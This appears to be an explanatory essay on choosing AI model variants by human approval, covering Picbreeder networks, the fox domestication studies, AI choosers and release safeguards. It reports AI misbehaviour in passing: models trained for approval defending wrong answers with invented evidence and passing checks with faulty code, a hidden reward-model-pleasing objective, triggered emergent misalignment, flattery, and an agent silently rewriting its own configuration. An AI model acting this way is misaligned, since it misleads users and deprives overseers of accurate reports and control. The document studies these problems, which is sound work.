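After the training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the texts and 18 on the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the checks people ran. A company that kept whichever version these people approved more often would have kept the more misleading one.

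People would surely have caught some of these errors with more time, but few users spend even three minutes checking an answer, so the time limit was generous compared with ordinary use. The models were also small and are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but people give them more difficult work, which is harder to check.

Selecting the variant whose answers people approve most often can favor the less accurate one. Suppose variant A answers 80% of questions correctly and variant B 70%, and people approve 95% of the correct answers from both. B's mistakes are more persuasive, so people approve 70% of them, compared with 30% of A's. People then approve 82% of A's answers and 87.5% of B's, so B is selected even though it makes 1.5 times as many mistakes.

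Developers can measure how often people approve wrong answers by mixing questions with known answers into the trial. For work without a known answer, they need people with the knowledge and time to check it, or they have to wait for the consequences. Users soon notice when a program crashes, but one with a security hole may run perfectly for years, so even a long trial may give them no reason to vote against it.

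### One picture from two different networks

A person can see everything a network outputs and still not know how it works inside. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a copy of Picbreeder's Skull, a network that draws a single picture. The copy has the same layout as the bred original and draws the same picture, but it works very differently inside.

Each neuron in such a network also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display each neuron's output as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and the later layers built on it. Separate neurons corresponded to the shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network contained only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the twelve layers before the final one showed a disorderly patchwork, and the symmetry appeared only in the final layer.

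Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation a unified factored representation. Such a network encodes each regularity once, reuses it wherever it applies, and keeps independent features apart. They call the other kind a fractured entangled representation, in which separate parts of the network handle the same regularity in different ways, and features that should be independent affect each other. They compare this second kind to a program full of copied code and special cases.

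The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways and usually broke its symmetry. The researchers picked the published examples to show each network at its best, but they also released the results for every weight. The same contrast appeared in two other Picbreeder pictures, and when the researchers changed many weights at once in random directions.

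Someone shown only the two finished skulls would have no reason to prefer either. The difference matters when somebody changes the networks, and developers regularly change their models by training them further. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested the effects of such changes in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of what a network has learned when it trains on something new.

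The simplest experiment used networks that compute the absolute value of a number, |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. The researchers trained each network further on positive numbers alone, repeatedly shifting it towards a V with a different slope and then back to the original. They then tested the networks on negative numbers, where a network built by hand around the symmetry had forgotten much less than networks trained from scratch. In similar tests with pictures, bred networks also forgot much less than gradient-trained copies that had started with the same output.

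A change could still ruin a well-organised network if it was too large or conflicted with the network's organisation. Even so, two variants that tie in every vote today may behave quite differently after the next update.

Breeding shows people this difference indirectly, because each offspring is a copy of its parent with changed weights. The bred skull's offspring would probably include recognisable skulls with new expressions, while most of the trained skull's offspring would look damaged. Lehman and Stanley suggest that Picbreeder favoured well-organised networks because users continued with pictures whose variations they found interesting. Developers could similarly train each finalist briefly in several directions and compare the results before choosing one. This might expose a badly organised model, but a well-organised one can still have harmful aims.

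### How much human choice contributed

The bred and trained skulls differ in other ways besides human selection. Picbreeder had no fixed target, and its algorithm, NEAT, let networks grow, whereas the trained copy had a fixed size and a finished picture to match. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which of these differences mattered most, but other experiments vary some of them separately.

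The algorithm alone is not enough. In Woolley and Stanley's fixed-target runs, the networks that matched the Crescent used an average of 20 functions and 26 connections, while the original used seven of each. The extra size suggests that these networks were disorganised but does not prove it. The runs also removed human choice and imposed a target at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Searching without a target may help even when people are not choosing, because Earle and colleagues found that a skull bred by AI choosers was less fractured than the gradient-trained one, though less neatly organised than the human-bred one.

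Wiring also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a bred network, gave its connections new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of the organisation returned, including a strong tendency towards symmetry. They also improved organisation without bred wiring, by training a densely connected network, repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others, and retraining what was left. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and produced clearer, more symmetrical features. Networks cut to the same size by three standard methods showed no such improvement.

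To score the networks, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. The three standard methods scored zero and their method scored above zero on every picture. But a network scores higher when its picture stays recognisable, so one that barely responds to weight changes could score well without being neatly organised.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, obtained more orderly networks with a fixed target and no human chooser. They trained a second network, the "organizer", to compress and reconstruct the patterns inside the first. The first network had to reproduce a Picbreeder butterfly while keeping its internal patterns easy to compress. The first network's picture was almost the same as that of an ordinary gradient-trained network, but its internal patterns reflected the butterfly's symmetry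 much better. In a separate test on a type of division problem, a small language-model-style network trained with this method needed about one-twelfth as much training before it could solve new problems.

| Network | What guided the search | Fixed target | How it changed | Internal organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull from Picbreeder | People | No | NEAT | Orderly |
| Crescent bred again | Formula | Yes | NEAT | Bloated |
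| Copy of the Skull | Pixel error | Yes | Gradient descent | Fractured |
| Retrained network with bred wiring | Pixel error | Yes | Gradient descent | Partly orderly |
| Butterfly with an organizer | Pixel error and regularity | Yes | Gradient descent | More orderly |

The skulls are therefore strong evidence that a network's output doesn't reveal its organisation, but weak evidence that human choice improves it. Both points apply to language models only by analogy, because the skulls came from networks with a few dozen neurons. Kumar and colleagues think the image generator's trouble with apes' thumbs comes from the same kind of disorganisation, because the program could evidently add a thumb to a human hand. They also report that GPT-3 added up pencils and pens correctly but got chickens and ducks wrong. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but they point out that a model can stop making an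 error because it has seen more examples, without becoming better organised inside.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how much outsiders can learn about a model's aims. The researchers first trained a language model on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, so it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

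Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden objective within three days. They searched the data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret more easily. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find the objective.

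Only the fourth team had its level of access, so its failure could be partly due to skill or luck. The game also made access to the data unusually valuable, because the training documents described the supposed errors in plain words. A real model might acquire an unwanted aim without any document that describes it. The result still bears on human selection, because the fourth team had the same kind of access as ordinary users, with the advantage of being experts who were looking for something wrong. A user comparing recipes would see that one unexpectedly included chocolate and might well vote for it.

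Even a careful trial has a further weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it.

### Traits that come along with the chosen one

Selection that produces exactly the desired trait may also produce others. The best-known example is the Russian fox experiment, which Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. He wanted to know whether selecting for tameness alone would also produce other features common in domestic animals. In each generation, the experimenters bred only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females, choosing those that reacted best to people. Within about ten generations, foxes were wagging their tails and whining for human attention.

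Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, which nobody had selected for. *The domestication of the larynx* gives the usual interpretation, that selecting for tameness also causes the other changes, and adds that a similar experiment with wild-caught rats also produced unselected changes. One of several mechanisms biologists have proposed is that tameness depends on changes to the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that also contributes to colouring, ears and jaws.

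*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Breeders there had kept foxes since the late nineteenth century and selected them for their fur and behaviour. A photograph from 1922 shows a farmer holding one in his arms. White patches, ears that were slow to stand up and changes in the breeding season had appeared on the Canadian farms decades before the Russian experiment.

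Lord and colleagues also propose three tests for a trait that is supposed to come with tameness. It should appear or spread when the selection begins, it should be more common in the selected animals than in unselected ones, and within the selected group, the tamest animals should be the most likely to have it. Curled tails occurred in 9% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and loss of colour in 12% and 1%. Slow-rising ears were about equally common in the two groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Lord and colleagues found no data for the third test on any of these traits. Both groups also descended from few animals, so chance alone could have made such traits common in one and rare in the other.

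Later measurements weakened the usual interpretation further. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, compared 73 skulls from tame, unselected and wild foxes. Skull shape differed about three times as much between wild and farmed foxes as between the two farmed groups. Wild foxes also had about 7% more room for the brain, relative to their size, than either farmed group. Life on the farms, or selection for surviving and breeding there, apparently affected the skulls more than selection for tameness did. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* reports that domestication traits also appeared in a line of Russian foxes bred for aggression.

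A reply to this critique, *Defining the domestication syndrome*, argues that the three tests are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. It defends a small core of such traits but agrees that there is little evidence that the same genes cause them all. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that tameness causes floppy ears, though it is still good evidence that selection can change behaviour quickly.

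The Canadian history also matters for the 2020 safety proposal, in which Ecoffet and colleagues cited the foxes as a sign that people can shape what an open-ended process has produced. Belyaev's foxes came from farms where people had been shaping their ancestors for over sixty years. When he tried the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and the project ended.

Developers could apply the three tests to language models, but they would need to measure traits that nobody is selecting for, starting with the first generation, and keep an unselected line of variants for comparison. Without that line, they could mistake an effect of repeated training for an effect of users' choices, much as researchers credited tameness with changes that had happened on the farms.

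Accidental hitchhiking is especially likely when a single winner becomes the parent of every later variant. Suppose each of 20 odd habits occurs in one of 15 variants, and none of them affects the choice. The chance that the winner has at least one of these habits is 1 − (14/15)²⁰, about 75%, and all of its descendants will start with any it has. Breeding from several parents makes one variant's odd habit less likely to spread to all the others.

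A narrow change has also produced an unwanted trait in a language model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose code contained security holes that the assistant didn't mention. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or people's lives. Yet when the trained model was asked a set of unrelated questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, while the original model gave none.

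This experiment had the controls that the fox study lacked. The researchers trained another copy on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class, and that copy did not change on the unrelated questions. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it mattered. Another version wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and its hostile answers also appeared mainly with the trigger. Anyone who tried this model without the trigger would have had little reason to reject it.

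The cause here was training on examples, so the case is only a parallel to selection among variants, but it suggests how the two could combine. If a company offers users several models from different training runs, they might choose one for its quick, working code and also get hostility that came from the same training. They could select against the hostility only if they encountered it and another variant lacked it. The second condition follows from the Price equation, which implies that choice has no effect on a trait that all the variants share equally.

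### Evidence for each kind of fault

Users' choices are enough to reveal only the first fault in this table.

| Fault | Why choices may miss it | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Irritating tone or habit | They usually don't | A few hundred comparisons |
| Common fault that nobody anticipated | A vote gives no reason | Free use with written comments |
| Rare fault | Ordinary variation in votes hides it | Thousands of tests, aimed at likely trouble spots, and user reports |
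| Persuasive mistake | People approve it | Questions with known answers, expert checking and later consequences |
| Fault in every variant | No alternative lacks it | A fixed standard or a model from elsewhere |
| Disorderly internal organisation | The output looks the same | Changed weights, further training and inspection of the network |
| Hidden objective | The behaviour looks harmless or helpful | Access to the weights and training data, with time to investigate |
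| Hitchhiking trait | People are choosing for something else | Tests of unselected traits and an unselected line for comparison |
| Different behaviour under test | The trial shows only the test behaviour | Records of real use, compared with the test results |

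## Replacing or assisting the human chooser

People tire quickly and overlook a lot, so researchers have tried having programs do some of the choosing. A program can learn one person's taste and judge candidates for them, or an AI model can replace the person entirely. People can also make the important choices themselves and leave the rest of the search to an algorithm.

### Predicting one person's taste

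Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, trained a predictor on one user's choices between pairs of candidates, long before developers trained language models in a similar way. The University of Illinois' patent on the method, *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, describes a user who picks the better of two candidates or calls them equal, and a program that draws an arrow from each winner to the loser. If A beat B and B beat C, the program counts A as better than C, although the user never compared them. For every candidate, it counts how many others are worse and how many are better, directly or through such a chain. It uses these counts to rank everything the user has seen, then fits a formula that predicts a candidate's rank from its code.

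A second algorithm searches for new codes that the formula ranks highly. The user compares these candidates with some of the old ones, the program refits the formula, and the cycle repeats.

The arrows also reveal contradictions. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the arrows form a loop, and the program breaks it by dropping the oldest choice. When people used the method to tune a speech synthesiser, only 2 of 15 sessions ended with contradictory choices. Developers could run the same check on anyone who compares language models, though someone whose choices don't contradict each other may still be consistently wrong.

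According to the patent, users needed only a third to a seventh as many evaluations as in ordinary interactive evolution. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person, with no experience of such methods, who solved Onemax, the toy problem of finding a string of all ones, for strings of 4 to 32 digits. The figure for ordinary interactive evolution was a theoretical estimate. Onemax also suits a simple predictor unusually well because each digit adds to the score independently.

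*Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, whose four-rule predictor saved about half of the human effort, also describes a more realistic test, the design of a vibrating part for a micromachine. The rules guessed users' scores correctly 77% of the time. The machine-learning predictors did well in validation but struggled with the variety in how real users scored. A reward model trained on many people's ratings also struggles to predict the ratings of anyone whose taste is unusual.

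Like reward models, these predictors also convert human judgments into a number, and an algorithm then searches for whatever scores highest. But in the method of Llorà and colleagues, the user sees the highest-scoring candidates found in every round, so a candidate whose score is too high will probably soon lose a comparison. The standard recipe for language models doesn't require anyone to read the answers that the reward model scores.

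### When the search finds the predictor's mistakes

*Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (2021) calls a candidate a "false optimum" if it scores best on the predictor but not on the real measure. A useful predictor can hardly avoid this risk. The simplest kind gives a new candidate the average score of the most similar ones the user has judged, so it can never rate anything above the best candidate so far. The University of Illinois patent rejects such predictors because they cannot guide a search to anything better. A predictor that can do so has to score candidates unlike any the user has judged, where it has the least evidence.

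A longer search makes the problem worse. Suppose a predictor's errors follow a bell curve and vary as much as the candidates' true quality. If the search scores 20 candidates and keeps the top one, that candidate will be 1.3 standard deviations better than average, and the predictor will overrate it by another 1.3. With 10,000 candidates, both figures rise to 2.7, so the search finds a better candidate but the predictor overrates it by twice as much. If a few errors are far larger than a bell curve allows, the top candidate may be no better than average. Fresh votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but rescoring with the same predictor repeats the error.

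The usual remedy is to keep checking the predictor against the real measure. *Benchmarking Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Recommender Systems* (2019) describes applying the real measure either to some candidates in every generation or to whole generations from time to time. This is easy when a computer can calculate the real measure, but when the measure is a person's taste, each check uses some of the attention that the predictor was meant to save.

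### An AI model in place of Picbreeder's users

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder in 2026 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that handles images and text, do the choosing. From the 15 pictures on each screen, it chose the parents of the next 15, and it published one picture after 20 generations. The researchers fixed the length of the sessions because the model had tended to publish one minor variation after another when sessions had no set length.

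All sessions shared one archive. At the start of each session, the model saw 100 published pictures and could branch from one of them or start from random pictures. Copies of the model with no memory of earlier sessions rated published pictures from 1 to 5. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran each setting six times.

They scored the archives in three ways. The first measures how closely the best picture for each of 1,824 nouns matches that noun, as judged by a separate model. The other two measure how varied the pictures are, one by their appearance and the other by the meaning of one-sentence captions that Gemini wrote for them.

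| Chooser | Match to nouns | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of its selections replaced by random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, with ten earlier steps in view | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
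| People on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With standard settings, Gemini matched the nouns almost as well as people had, but its archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox and fishbone shapes and were hardly more varied than those produced by random choice. Replacing some of its selections with random ones increased the variety, and the objects became harder to recognise only when more selections were replaced.

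The comparison with people is flawed because Gemini's instructions were to evolve pictures that "resemble familiar real-world objects", while Picbreeder gave its users no such goal. Some of the loss of variety may therefore come from the instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

The archives also show what can happen when one model both makes the choices and judges the results. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, displays the top-rated pictures from a run in which the model could see its ten previous steps. All of them show the lid of a soda can from above, and all have the full rating of 5.00. Earle and colleagues suspect that seeing more of its past choices led the model to reinforce aims it had already settled on. The raters had no such record, but they were copies of the same model and apparently favored the same pictures. Developers who use one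 copy of a model to select variants and another to check the selection could be misled in the same way.

To imitate a crowd, the researchers gave Gemini a different one-sentence personality in each session, such as a dislike of pictures that feel heavy. When there were only ten personalities, one that was looking for terracotta red filled part of an archive with nearly identical red rectangles. With 1,000 personalities, the archives were almost as visually varied as the human one, but 10% to 20% of the pictures were dense grey patterns in which people could recognise nothing. The other runs produced almost no such patterns.

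Earle and colleagues suggest that a noisy pattern may satisfy many vague personalities. These patterns also had the most varied captions, by a wide margin. Noise that Gemini had both bred and captioned therefore probably inflated the only score on which the AI choosers beat people, by 0.734 to 0.730. The patterns look like a false optimum, because they did well by the model's standards but gave people nothing to recognise.

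Gemini 3 Pro was a worse chooser than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom shapes, while smaller models drifted towards noise. All of these models are now old, but the result is a reason to test a model's judgment as a chooser separately from its general ability.

One of the smaller models did breed a skull, and the researchers examined its network as Kumar and colleagues had examined the two earlier skulls. They changed one weight at a time by up to 1 in either direction and looked at the changes that altered the picture most. The picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, whereas similar changes had wrecked the conventionally trained skull. But no weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, as weights in the human-bred network had. The AI-bred skull thus fell between the other two, but it was also a cruder drawing than either, and a comparison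 of three networks cannot show how much the chooser mattered.

An AI chooser doesn't get tired, but it can cost as much as a person. A run that published about 10,000 pictures, in which the AI chooser saw each session's full history, cost around $10,000, or about a dollar per session. A person paid $20 an hour who spent ten seconds on each of 20 screens would cost about the same. An AI chooser therefore saves more money when each judgment takes a person minutes, as with long answers, but those judgments are also the hardest for people to check.

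### Letting people steer an automatic search

Woolley and Stanley took the opposite approach in their 2014 maze experiment, leaving the judgment to people and using the computer to find better options for them. The screen showed the paths of 12 simulated robots. The user selected the promising ones and pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred ordinary offspring from them, and "Optimize" bred robots that finished closer to the exit. "Novelty" ran a background search with 250 robots and filled the screen with ones that had ended up somewhere new.

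For this search, the novelty of a robot *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar robots found so far:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ).

Here μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest of these robots, *k* was 15, and the distance between two robots was the distance between the places where they stopped. The computer offered robots that differed from everything already tried, whether or not they were good.

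| Method | Medium maze: robots tried | Medium maze: human choices | Hard maze: robots tried | Hard maze: human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with all three buttons | 6,729 | 30 | 7,481 | 32 |
| People without "Novelty" | 12,741 | 149 | 24,447 | 1,180 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | none | 33,320 | none |

On the hard maze, the novelty button cut the average number of human choices by 97%, and a solution took under seven minutes. People used it for 59% of their choices there, mostly early on, and tended to switch to "Optimize" at the end. The average without the button is unreliable because the number of choices varied enormously between runs, and different people did those runs. But the button also reduced the number of choices fivefold on the medium maze.

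Unlike a learned predictor, this method doesn't guess what the user wants, so the search has no model of the user's taste to exploit. But it needs a way to measure how much two behaviours differ, which is much harder for a chatbot than for a robot in a maze.

In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) used a similar combination to find out what groups of very simple robots can do. Their program regularly showed a person the most novel behaviours it had found so far. This method found 91% more distinct behaviours than an automatic search that sorted its finds into groups at the end, and 28% more than a search guided only by a person. The automatic search had hidden rare behaviours by grouping them with common ones. The percentages are based on averages over three runs, and a person decided which behaviours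 counted as interesting and distinct.

A program can also look for varied options closer to what the user likes. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas and Liapis, 2023) describes a program that breeds floor plans and shows the user a few varied alternatives that all resemble their last choice. In tests with simulated users, this suited their tastes better than a standard quality diversity search but explored less of the design space.

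Human guidance can mislead a search when people misunderstand the task. In *EvoRobogami* (2022), people designed robots, and an algorithm evolved better ones from them. The human designs helped on two kinds of terrain. In a valley, however, they scored 1.24 on average, while searches without human designs eventually reached an average of 6.52. The researchers concluded that people had found the task difficult and had steered the search towards poor designs. Adding random robots to the starting population helped offset such mistakes.

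### Whether such combinations are safer

Each of these experiments measured how quickly a search worked, how varied its products were or how well they performed. In 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether combining human choice with novelty search could also make the products safer, and no published experiment appears to have answered that question.

Researchers could start with the maze, running the same search with and without human choosers and counting how often the surviving robots hit a wall. They would not tell the choosers what counts as harm. Human choice could reduce or increase the number of collisions. People might reject reckless robots that a formula would keep, but a button that requests novelty would also bring more extreme behaviour onto the screen.

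Two recent systems that use language models to evolve strategies or rules measure safety, but people don't choose the survivors in either, so the results don't show what human selection would add. In *DarwinTOD* (2026), language models evolve strategies for dialogue systems that carry out tasks for users. Experts rated the strategies for safety and other qualities without knowing which model had produced them or in which generation. All the models scored high on safety, which the researchers credit to AI agents criticising each other's work. *Enmo Safety* (2026) evolves protective rules around an existing language model and uses automatic tests to decide which to keep.

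Combining human choice with novelty search could also help safety indirectly, by revealing what needs testing. The 23 behaviours that Mattson and colleagues found included one in which some robots tried to surround others that were escaping, and one in which a line of robots chased the rest. Nobody had designed either behaviour. A similar search in a closed simulation could give developers a longer list of hazards to check before a release.

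### Building user choice into a release

A company can supplement users' judgment by excluding some variants before users see them, letting experts block a popular one, running longer trials, or testing the winner on something that wasn't used to choose it.

**Safety tests before the users' choice.** OpenAI ran safety tests before A/B tests in early 2025, and a failure could block a release. *Enmo Safety*, a research prototype from November 2026, similarly keeps an update only if the update reduces unsafe behaviour on a set of test prompts without causing more refusals of harmless requests. Without the second condition, an update that made the model refuse everything would pass. The system also saves every version so that it can restore an earlier one exactly.

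Such tests protect users during the trial and can remove faults that users would reward. They can also save users' attention, which is why *Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists* (Machado, Cardoso and colleagues, 2005) proposed filtering out candidates before a person sees them. But developers have to write the tests, and each test detects only the faults it was written to detect. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so its tests did not stop the GPT-4o update.

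Testing variants for harm before a user trial, rather than testing only the winner afterward, matters more for the people in the trial than for the final result. Suppose one variant in ten is harmful, and a test catches 90% of harmful variants but also rejects 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that users are three times as likely to pick any given harmful variant as any given harmless one, perhaps because it flatters them. With many variants to choose from and no test, a harmful one would win about 25% of the time. Testing first reduces that to about 3.4%, and so does testing only the winner, if the company runs a new trial each time the winner fails. But if the company tests only winners, 10% of the variants in the trial are harmful instead of about 1%, and about a quarter of trials have to be repeated.

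**Experts who can block a release.** After managers overruled testers' doubts about GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. This covers faults that nobody has written a test for, and it keeps popularity from deciding whether a model launches. The promise does not show that experts have stopped any launch.

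A veto takes expert time and will sometimes block a good model. Suppose each of five experts notices a subtle fault 40% of the time and wrongly objects to 5% of sound variants, independently of the others. If one objection blocks a release, the panel catches 92% of faulty variants but also blocks 23% of sound ones. If two objections are required, the panel catches 66% and blocks only 2%. A company could investigate variants that draw one objection and reject those that draw two or more.

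**Longer trials.** OpenAI also announced an additional "alpha" phase for some models, in which volunteers would give direct feedback before launch. Such a phase could last long enough to reveal faults that develop over many conversations, and volunteers can explain what bothers them. Month-long experiments with chatbots suggest that a warm manner becomes less appealing to users over time, though they may grow more attached. But the extra phase would delay launch, and the sample would be biased because volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts. Assigning ordinary users at random would reduce the bias.

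Time matters even more for agents that can change themselves. Sheth and colleagues recount a report that an agent built with OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A one-week trial would have missed it, and people who approved the original version would know little about the version that exists a month later. A company releasing such an agent would have to repeat its tests after each change or prevent the agent from making changes without permission.

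**Tests that play no part in selection** correct for the luck in the winner's score and can show whether variants have merely adapted to the selection tests. Since September 2025, if a model was first tested anonymously, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In *DarwinTOD*, experts rated a random sample of strategies that the system had already evolved. The test prompts in *Enmo Safety* cannot serve this purpose for its own updates, because they determine which updates survive.

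The extra testing takes time and money, and the developers must not see the questions beforehand. A company also uses up such a test by acting on the result. If it rejects variants until one passes, the test has become part of the selection, and the company needs new questions to find out how good that variant is.
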